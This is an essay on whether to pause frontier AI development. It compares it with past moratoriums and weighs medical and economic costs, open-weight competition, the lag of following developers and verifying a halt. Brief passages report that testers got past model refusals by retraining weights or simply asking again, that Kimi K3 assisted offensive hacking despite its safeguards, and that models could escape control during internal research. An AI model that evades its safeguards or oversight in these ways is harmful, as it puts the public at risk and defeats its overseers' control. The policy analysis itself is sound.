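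About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They still didn't know how dangerous recombinant DNA experiments were, but they decided that most could go ahead under containment matched to the estimated risk, with sealed laboratories for the worst cases and weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab. They kept a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned this into formal guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them substantially within three years. The pause probably didn't delay research much. Researchers made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a drug in 1982. It's unclear whether the pause prevented any harm, since the disasters people feared didn't happen after it ended either.

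The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied with the guidelines, and in July 1976 it imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It also appointed a board of residents to study the issue. None of them worked in the field, and the chair was a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. The council extended the moratorium once, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions, and the moratorium ended after seven months. People who can't judge the science may still be able to decide that safeguards are good enough.

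The US government's pause on gain-of-function research took longer. In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause was to last until officials had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a policy for reviewing such work. It stopped 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health later let ten of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review process.

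In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett lists the US funding pause on gain-of-function research among the moratoriums that were "quickly lifted", but it lasted 38 months. A pause of the same length on new AI models, starting when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, would have run until May 2026. President Trump reopened the issue in May 2025, when he ordered a new funding pause on dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy.

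### What separates the short halts from the long ones

| Halt | Length | What would satisfy the condition | Who could declare it satisfied | Date for a decision | Who wanted to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Better knowledge of the hazards, or containment | Scientists, then a funding agency | A meeting in early 1975 | The scientists who had paused |
| Gain-of-function | 38 months | A risk assessment and a new policy | White House and health department | None fixed | Virologists |
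| GM crops in Europe | About 5½ years | Labelling and tracing laws | Member governments and the Commission | None | Seed companies and exporting countries |
| Nuclear plants in California | 50 years so far | A demonstrated and approved disposal technology | State commission, after federal approval | January 1978 only | Utilities, on and off |

The three shorter halts ended when people agreed on procedures. No one had to prove that the technology was safe, which would have been impossible at Asilomar. This difference applies to AI better than any other. A regulator can write a blind test with planted flaws and a pass mark, much as the National Institutes of Health wrote containment rules, but it can't create the science needed for complete reverse engineering. In that respect, an understanding requirement might be even harder to satisfy than California's law, since engineers have at least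 had a detailed plan for burying waste.

The wording of Berg's letter also mattered because it allowed containment as an alternative to knowledge. An AI law could do the same, for example by letting a developer release an unexplained model to a small group of users under close monitoring. But a chatbot with millions of users has no obvious equivalent to bacteria that can't survive outside a laboratory, so containment suits internal deployment and limited releases much better than general release.

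Naming a decision-maker doesn't seem to be enough to end a ban. California named one in its statute and has waited the longest, because the Energy Commission can recognise a disposal technology but can't build a repository or make a federal agency approve one. The health department, by contrast, could end the gain-of-function pause by finishing its own paperwork. A law that told a clearly named AI regulator to wait for "scientific consensus" would put that regulator in the commission's position.

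Review dates helped when reviewers had something they could approve. In Cambridge, the council had a set of precautions to vote on. In Sacramento, the 1978 deadline led to a prompt negative answer, and the law didn't require a second review. For AI, a review date would probably make more difference if the rule lapsed on that date unless legislators renewed it. The Cambridge moratorium worked that way, and the council renewed it only once.

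The effect of pressure from people who wanted to resume is harder to separate from other factors. Californian utilities initially fought the ban up to the Supreme Court. They presumably lost interest as reactors became more expensive and other sources of power remained available. Interest returned when the state set a target of fully clean electricity by 2045, and unions and the largest utilities in Southern California backed Calderon's study.

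AI developers are richer than the virologists and have more to lose than the utilities did. California's exempted reactors ran for decades, whereas an AI model already on sale when a ban began might look outdated within a year or two, particularly if foreign competitors kept improving. These differences are a reason to expect a broad halt on AI to end sooner than the nuclear one, perhaps through a weaker standard. But opponents of AI could also be stronger than opponents of nuclear power were, because far more people fear losing their jobs to AI than ever feared losing them to a power station.

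Four cases can't establish how often conditional bans become permanent. Even if they were a random sample, one long halt in four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81% (95% confidence interval). They aren't a random sample, because people remember California's law for lasting so long and Asilomar for going so smoothly, while an eight-year delay to a minor product would be overlooked. Adding the laws in Wisconsin and Kentucky would raise the share of long halts, but those states and California were all waiting for the same federal repository, so their laws are closer to one case than to three.

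## The medical and economic benefits that a pause would delay

Barring new frontier models would leave the existing ones available, along with narrow scientific tools such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. A pause would therefore delay only the additional benefits of the next models, which would be small at first and grow with each year of waiting.

### How the cost grows

Suppose that each year of new releases would add *g* dollars to the yearly benefit people get from AI, and that a pause freezes the benefit at its present level. Over a pause of *T* years, the total loss is

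*gT*²/2

so a pause that lasts twice as long costs four times as much. If *g* is $20 billion, a one-year pause costs $10 billion and a ten-year pause costs $1 trillion.

The benefit would keep growing during a pause, because people would go on finding uses for the models they had. This might offset much of the loss for the first year or two. But if AI was speeding up AI research, the loss could later grow faster than the formula implies.

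The loss also depends heavily on whether developers keep training better models in private during the pause. If they do, they can release the latest one when the pause ends, and most of the loss stops then. If the rule holds back development too, every later model arrives late, and people go on losing benefits long after the pause ends.

Some of the best medical evidence for AI comes from tools that a pause wouldn't affect. In a trial of over 100,000 women that BioWorld reported in February 2026, software for reading mammograms reduced the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings by 12%. That software does one job and isn't a frontier model. A rule that covered only public deployment would also let Anthropic keep using its newest models in its own biology laboratory, while a university laboratory would be limited to older ones.

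### Amodei's forecast for medicine

The largest claim about what a long pause would delay concerns medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress into five to ten years. That period begins when what he calls powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026.

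He estimates that biology produces roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that together these arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks a larger supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters, and many could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them in parallel. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in a single year, because cells take days to grow and animal experiments take months.

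The argument is weak where it infers a shortage of talent from the talent of the discoverers, because the same pattern would appear if a few laboratories had the best instruments and data. McCarty replied in *Levers for Biological Progress* that biology lacks the datasets and tools to make full use of so much intelligence. Amodei accepts that the data are poor, but he expects AI to invent better instruments and run better experiments, as human biologists do.

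Even if he's right, a pause would delay much of this progress only if it postponed powerful AI. Keeping a slightly better chatbot off the market for a year would delay very of little of it. Postponing powerful AI by ten years would make all of it ten years late, and many people would die of diseases that medicine could otherwise have cured by then. In November 2026 Amodei gave AI's "great benefits" as one of his reasons for opposing a pause, yet he also called for slower development. He evidently thinks slower development is worth delaying medical progress by some months.

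### The record of AI-designed drugs

The trial record of AI-discovered drugs is much less dramatic. In human testing, Phase 1 mainly checks safety, Phase 2 gives the first real indication of whether the drug works, and Phase 3 tries to confirm it in many more patients. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports a 2024 analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase 1 but only four of ten in Phase 2. The Phase 1 rate is well above the industry's usual 40% to 65%, while the Phase 2 rate is typical. With only ten drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer Phase 2 rate of 45%, compared with 29% for the whole industry, but this is also based on limited data.

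If AI raised success in Phase 1 from 50% to 85% and changed nothing else, a drug entering trials would be 1.7 times as likely to reach patients. But companies may have achieved the high rate partly by choosing easier drugs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites critics who point out that most AI programmes target well-understood diseases with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

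No AI-designed drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the closest to approval. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports that in two Phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo and 30% on an older pill. Takeda, which owns the drug, expects an FDA decision in the first quarter of 2027.

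BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that zasocitinib also cleared the skin completely in more than 2.5 times as many patients as Sotyktu, a rival already on sale. But both drugs act on the same protein, so the software helped chemists find a better molecule for a known target, and they had finished it before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

For rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a fatal scarring of the lungs), AI chose the target as well. The developer, Insilico Medicine, went from target to preclinical candidate in about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. In a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, the amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo, AJMC reports. The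 published confidence intervals imply a difference of about 119 ml, with a 95% range from roughly −10 to 250 ml, so chance could still explain it. A Phase 3 trial with 320 patients should settle whether the effect is real, but it will run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

Other companies have been less successful. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's clinical failures, lists Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited efficacy, and a cancer programme that Exscientia dropped after seeing a competitor's data.

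This record is weak evidence about the benefits that a pause on frontier models would delay. Specialised software produced zasocitinib and rentosertib, and a pause would not affect such software. The failures don't refute Amodei either, because most drugs that frontier models help design in 2026 won't finish their trials until the 2030s.

### Trials and other delays that remain

Trials take up most of the time needed to develop a cancer drug. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three trial phases, whereas getting from a target to the first trial usually takes three to six years. If AI cut that earlier stage from four and a half years to two, the whole process would shrink from about 15 years to 13, a 16% reduction.

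Amodei responds that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so testing a drug that works twice as well takes only a quarter as many. He points to the COVID vaccines, which took nine months to approve. His argument is good for drugs with quick, large effects but weaker for drugs that prevent dementia or slow ageing, because researchers still have to wait to see who gets ill.

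AI could help more by predicting which drugs will fail. Regulators approve around 12% of drug candidates, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, and that rate has changed little in decades. The start-up BioinvestGPT simulates trials on virtual patients and has correctly forecast the results of five out of six real trials. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 11% of the time, so this isn't yet strong evidence. But if a future general model could make such forecasts reliably, it would save far more time than faster chemistry, and a pause that kept it from drug companies would delay much greater benefits.

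In September 2026, Anthropic announced what seemed to be a discovery in biology by a frontier model. The company had asked Claude to search DNA databases for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd enzyme. Amodei said it might be a new way to edit genes, but nobody has established what it does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

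Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same system for four years. His group had also used Anthropic's models for three years, sharing unpublished findings with them. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he worries that Anthropic might have trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that it knew of no earlier publication.

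Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what either side has published, but it matters less than it seems to for estimating the benefits a pause would delay. If Mestre's group already had the result, Claude could at most have brought forward its announcement. If Claude found it independently, it did in a day what Anthropic estimates would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Either way, turning such a finding into a treatment would still take years of laboratory work.

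### Estimates for the economy

Economists' estimates of how much AI will raise productivity differ by a factor of more than 20. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He assumes that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that companies can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. An average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks would then raise productivity by a total of 0.66% over the decade.

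Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) but took the inputs from other studies. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that widespread adoption could add about 1.5 points a year, partly because it expected AI to affect far more tasks.

Part of each gain would come from models already on sale, so none of these figures is the cost of a pause. The estimates in the table below assume that half the gain depends on new releases. They use the formula *gT*²/2 for an American economy of $30 trillion a year and ignore growth from other causes and any losses after the pause.

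| Source of the productivity estimate | One-year pause | Five-year pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | $5 billion | $125 billion | $500 billion |
| Aghion and Bunel | $50 billion | $1.3 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | $110 billion | $2.8 trillion | $11 trillion |

The figure of one-half is a guess, and it is probably too high for the first years of a pause, because businesses are slow to use the AI they already have. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025*, published that November, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents somewhere in the business, and 39% said AI had had some effect on earnings.

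National accounts also omit much of what consumers gain from AI, since many people use it for free. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, which, multiplied by 82 million users and 12 months, came to about $97 billion for 2024. This is an estimate of consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. People would keep this surplus during a pause, because they would still have the tools they were asked about. To estimate what they would lose, researchers would have to ask how much money they would accept to go without next year's model, which they have never tried.

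Programming gives the best evidence on what better models add, because programmers have already used several generations of AI tools. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer took the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone took it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. In four large app stores, the total use of new apps did not rise.

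Their explanation is that people still have to review and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single human stage, if *X* is the amount of code relative to its level before AI and the two inputs have equal weight, output is

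*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

Output rises by 24% when *X* is 2.8, which matches the 180% increase, and by only 26% when *X* is infinite. Delaying a model that only wrote code faster would therefore sacrifice almost no further output. If the model could also do the reviewing, it would remove the bottleneck, and the output lost to a delay could be very large.

The study doesn't show which kind the next models will be. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it has no direct measure of quality. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. METR (2026) said in February that its follow-up was unreliable because so many programmers refused to work without AI, though it thought AI was probably speeding them up more than before. Their refusal is evidence that they value the tools, but they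 would also keep those tools during a pause.

### What drug regulation shows about delay

Economists have more experience measuring the losses from delaying drugs. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Companies had been introducing about 41 new drugs a year, but over the rest of the decade they introduced about 16 a year.

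Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) estimated what would have happened without the 1962 drug amendments. He used the size of the drug market to predict that companies would have kept introducing about 41 new drugs a year. He then estimated the consumer surplus lost from the missing drugs and subtracted the money patients saved by not buying useless ones, which he thought was small. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs. Much of it came from drugs that companies never developed, which a count of months spent waiting for approval would have missed.

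Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins objected in 1975 that Peltzman had inferred a drug's value from how much of it people bought, since doctors and patients often can't tell what works. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas showed in 1978 that the productivity of drug research had fallen in Britain too, though less steeply, so the American law was only part of the cause. Useless drugs also turned out to be common. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products from before the law and judged 1,051 of them ineffective. Peltzman was probably right that the law delayed or prevented some valuable drugs, but his net figure is doubtful.

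A later approach counts years of life. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which made approvals faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the earlier access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. This method doesn't require guessing a drug's value from its sales, but it does require knowing what each drug does for patients, and nobody can know the equivalent for an AI model before release.

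### Choosing how strict to be

The right amount of caution depends on what people lose by waiting. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated it for 25 of the deadliest diseases. Regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. The paper found that they should accept a chance of about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has no good treatment, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

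A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Let *r* be the expected harm from approving every drug divided by the expected harm from refusing every drug. Let *d* be how far apart the trial results of good and bad drugs lie on average, measured in standard errors. To minimise the expected harm, the regulator should approve a drug only if its result exceeds the average for bad drugs by more than

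*d*/2 + ln(*r*)/*d*

standard errors. The table uses *d* = 3.24, which describes a typical large trial.

| Harm ratio *r* | Bad products approved | Good products refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 2% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 70% |

An AI regulator could use the same reasoning, but one frontier model might help some users look for cancer drugs and others write advertisements, so no single threshold would suit both uses. A regulator could come closer to the drug approach by letting cancer researchers use a model under conditions that it wouldn't accept for the public.

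The other difference is who gets hurt. Apart from cases such as thalidomide, the victims of a bad drug are the patients who took it. If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have used the model. Peltzman's method would leave them out, because they aren't buyers and have no demand curve. Including them could raise *r* so much that a regulator might sensibly refuse 70% of the good models. People who never use AI can also benefit from it, for example by taking a drug it helped discover, and those benefits lower *r*. Drug research can't be used to estimate the size of either effect for AI.

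As *d* approaches zero, tests lose their ability to distinguish good models from bad ones. Under the formula, the best threshold then becomes infinitely strict if *r* is above one, so the regulator should refuse every model, and infinitely lax if *r* is below one, so the regulator should approve every model. A halt can therefore be the right policy even though it blocks good models, but only while the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit and no available test can separate dangerous models from safe ones.

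## Whether development would move to less careful developers

Refusing to approve a dangerous model prevents harm only if nobody else builds and releases a similar one. If one country required mechanistic understanding before deployment, AI development and use could continue outside the rule in three ways. Companies in other countries could take the lead in developing frontier models. Users could switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The regulated companies could keep training better models and use them only in-house.

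### Development moves abroad

If the United States adopted the rule alone, American companies would stop releasing new frontier models. Foreign companies couldn't sell theirs to Americans either, but they could sell them to everyone else, and the income would pay for their next training runs. Once a foreign model overtook the last American release, a foreign company and its government would make the safety decisions about the best model on sale.

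In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose predicts that a pause would shift development to less careful developers. She assumes that a realistic pause would leave out some major countries, because each could gain enormously by refusing to sign or by cheating. She expects governments that stayed out to seize the chance to attract AI companies. The researchers who cared least about safety would be the first to join foreign labs, and many of them could do so remotely. Others would run illegal labs in their own countries, using computers in countries that hadn't paused.

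She admits that some of this is probably wrong. Much of it also fits a ban on training better than a rule about release, because a researcher who can legally train frontier models in San Francisco has little reason to do it in secret. But remote use of foreign computers is already common. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* calls it an open secret that Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia.

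### Users switch to open-weight models

A business that couldn't buy next year's American model could download an existing open-weight model and adapt it. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the French company Mistral those of Large 4. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two slightly older Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

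A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights permanently removes those options, and that people who have the weights can often train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Retraining isn't always necessary, since AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks by asking a few more times.

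A rule that defined frontier models by training computation might not cover these models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold in the Sanders–Casar pause and just over a quarter of GPT-4's total. On Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests, Kimi K2.5 scored 148. GPT-4 scored 126, and GPT-5, released less than six months before Kimi K2.5, scored 150. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but each cut would bring more developers under the rule.

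### Companies keep their best models to themselves

If the rule covered only public deployment, the regulated companies would use their next model for their own coding and research, where it would help build a successor that they couldn't sell either. They might also sell what the unapproved model produced, for example by licensing a drug they had designed with it.

The gap between what employees could use and what the public could use would grow quickly. In the 37 months after GPT-4 came out, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 159. If releases had stopped with GPT-4 while training continued at the same pace, a few companies would have had GPT-5.5 Pro to themselves by April 2026. In practice, lost sales would slow training, unless investors thought the internal uses were valuable enough to pay for it.

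Keeping a model in-house reduces the risk that outsiders will misuse it, but not the risk that it will escape control during research. *Pause For Thought* suggests that AI could become powerful enough to endanger people from inside a test environment, before any official had approved it. It also describes Quintin Pope's view that the greatest threat from AI is the concentration of power, which unreleased models would increase.

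Supporters of an understanding requirement should probably worry about this route first, because it doesn't depend on a foreign rival and could begin the day the law took effect. The limits Amodei wants on using new models to build their successors would address it, but a rule that covered only release would not.

### How far behind the followers are

A country that halted development alone would keep its lead only if the halt was shorter than the time its rivals needed to catch up. No one measures that lead directly, but most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag behind closed models is a reasonable guide. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an average lag of four months since January, compared with three in Epoch AI's previous measurement.

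In July, AISI published a comparison of hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

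AISI warns that open models may not repeat the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Later evidence is consistent with that warning. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

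The newest figures for general ability come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which on 3 December put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The gap looks larger in Tom's Hardware, which reports that the same Kimi model scores 47 on a widely used index while the leading Claude model scores 65. The two findings can both be true because the lag in days measures how long ago a leader had a similar score, not how far the leaders have advanced since.

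Public tests may also make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, although some of the difference may come from poor hosting of the open models. One objection, raised in the newsletter Interconnects, is that standard tests run every model with the same simple tools instead of the software that model was trained to use. All this evidence is consistent with a lead of three months to a little over a year.

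### How long a lead lasts

Let *L* be the lead, and let *s* be the speed at which followers advance after the leaders stop, as a share of the frontier's earlier pace. They catch up after

*L*/*s*

The table shows the result in months. The speeds are illustrative.

| Lead | Followers keep the full pace | Half the pace | One-fifth of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 35 |
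| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| 24 months | 24 | 48 | 120 |

The illustrative median waits to meet an understanding requirement ranged from about six years to forever. For a seven-month lead to last even six years, followers would have to slow to about a tenth of the earlier pace. This calculation assumes that development halts. If American companies continued training in private, they could keep their technical lead while losing customers.

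Amodei's plan is to use part of a one- or two-year lead to work on interpretability, but the measured gaps are mostly shorter than a year. Without controls on chip exports, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, which would make any slowdown "essentially impossible". He also expected a mature diagnostic tool to take five to ten years, so using the lead this way makes sense only near the end of that period, when one more year might be enough.

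In a version of this idea that *Pause For Thought* calls a surgical pause, the leading developer would stop just before AI became dangerous and restart just before its rivals caught up. A single company could do this without a law or a treaty if it knew when AI was about to become dangerous and how far ahead of its rivals it was. A pause under an understanding requirement would start when the law took effect and end when the science was advanced enough to meet the requirement, regardless of when AI became dangerous or whether rivals had caught up.

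### The jump when a pause ends

A long pause on training could also create the compute overhang that Barnett described. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose argues that a realistic pause would cover AI training but not chip research, since AI chips are also used for games and science. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after 20 years.

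Existing models would improve during the pause, because cheaper computing would let them try many answers to a problem and check their work. Belrose fears a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends more than the level eventually reached. When progress is gradual, researchers can use well-tested AI systems to help check slightly stronger ones, but after a jump they would have no well-tested system close to the new model in capability.

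The number of AI systems would jump too. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* points out that a company can run many copies of a model on the supercomputer that trained it, so a larger supercomputer means more copies on the first day.

This is a good argument against a long ban on training that ends all at once, but it may overstate the jump. Belrose says that returns to computing power diminish fairly sharply. Training GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much computation as training GPT-3 had three years earlier, so a factor of 16 isn't unprecedented, but better algorithms would add to it. A government could raise the limit on training in steps, although Belrose doubts that politicians would stick to a careful schedule. If the rule covered only release, developers wouldn't build up unused computing power, but the public might receive several generations of models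 at once.

### Are the followers less careful?

Published comparisons support the claim that the followers are less careful, though the gap is smaller than one might expect. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the superintelligence statement, has outside experts grade AI companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Every other company scored in the D range, including Meta and xAI as well as the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable AI.

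The index relies heavily on what companies publish, so it may undervalue precautions they keep private. Still, the American companies most likely to fall behind under the rule also have the best grades. If foreign rivals overtook them, the most advanced AI would come from companies with poor safety records rather than mediocre ones.

Direct tests support this. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped the government testers with offensive hacking and that its safeguards didn't prevent this. How a company releases its models also matters, because even a very careful company can't monitor a model's users after publishing its weights.

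### What could slow the followers

Halting the leading developers might also slow those behind them. Followers read the leaders' research, hire their staff and, most directly, train their own models on the answers of better ones, a practice called distillation. Tom's Hardware says that many people credit distillation for much of China's progress, though several leading Chinese developers deny it. A rule on release would weaken this method, because outsiders couldn't query any model newer than the last public one.

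Chips are another constraint. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines TSMC needs. The American government recently tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. But DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and *Pause For Thought* predicts that China's own chips will eventually be good enough.

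Tom's Hardware suggests that combined limits on chips and distillation could increase China's lag to nine months, from between three and six. That would be a large increase, but it's a forecast, and it assumes that the leaders keep advancing. Nobody has observed how fast followers advance once the leaders stop. The followers would probably slow down considerably, since inventing is harder than copying, but a 90% slowdown lasting six years is a lot to expect.

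Large markets can also spread their rules abroad. Many companies adopted parts of Europe's data protection law worldwide because one set of practices was cheaper than two. The same could happen with a safety test that developers could pass. It's much less likely with a standard that nobody can meet, because developers couldn't comply and would sell elsewhere. Meta did this in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from Europe, as did American farmers when they kept planting GM crops during Europe's halt.

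### Checking an international halt

If every major country stopped together, none would have to give up a lead. In September 2026, after a summit between their presidents, the United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomes the channel and wants more coordination with China on safety, but he also wants to keep the export controls. Neither government has agreed to halt anything, but officials who exchange incident reports might learn enough about each other's work to make a later agreement easier.

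A halt on releases would be easy to check, because anyone can see what is on sale. But a government could honour it while training stronger models for its army, so rivals would want proof that training had stopped too. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, propose a global "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to computing power through technical controls, regulation and a system for tracing it. Governments would need an agreed limit on training, records of who owns the chips, a way to check what large data centres are computing and a plan for dealing with cheats.

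Lower limits are harder to check. At typical efficiency, about 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. They would use roughly four megawatts, as much electricity as a few thousand American homes. Inspectors could use satellite images to find the largest AI data centres, which use hundreds of megawatts. But a four-megawatt site would be easy to hide in an ordinary industrial building, so inspectors would have to rely on records of chip sales.

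Access may be a bigger obstacle to verifying a pause than technology. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that a moratorium would need every government and every computer company to obey it, and that states won't let their rivals inspect their advanced hardware and software. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether the United States would accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that China was complying. The essay still presents nuclear arms control as the right model, with agreed limits, crisis channels and verification where possible.

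Manheim answers that a treaty can do good without working perfectly. His examples, reported in *Pause For Thought*, include arms limitation treaties and the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals. Belrose thinks AI would be too useful for such comparisons to hold, and the ozone case partly supports her, because industry had found substitutes for the chemicals. Nuclear treaties are better evidence for Manheim, because although several countries built the bomb despite them, probably fewer did so than would have without them.

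### The power needed to enforce it

Belrose would worry about even a workable global halt because, like Barnett, she fears the power that a world authority would need to enforce it. She has put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30% to 40% if such a halt succeeded, and the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals at only 1% to 2%. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the halt would have to remove at least 30 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile, so even Alexander's estimate of a 20% chance that AI destroys the world wouldn't justify it. Her case against a global halt therefore depends more on her tyranny estimate than on her optimism about AI.

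Enforcement could also cause a war. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a worldwide halt, telling governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." States could use sabotage instead, as Israel did against Iran's nuclear programme, but *Pause For Thought* notes that great powers would risk a wider conflict by sabotaging each other.

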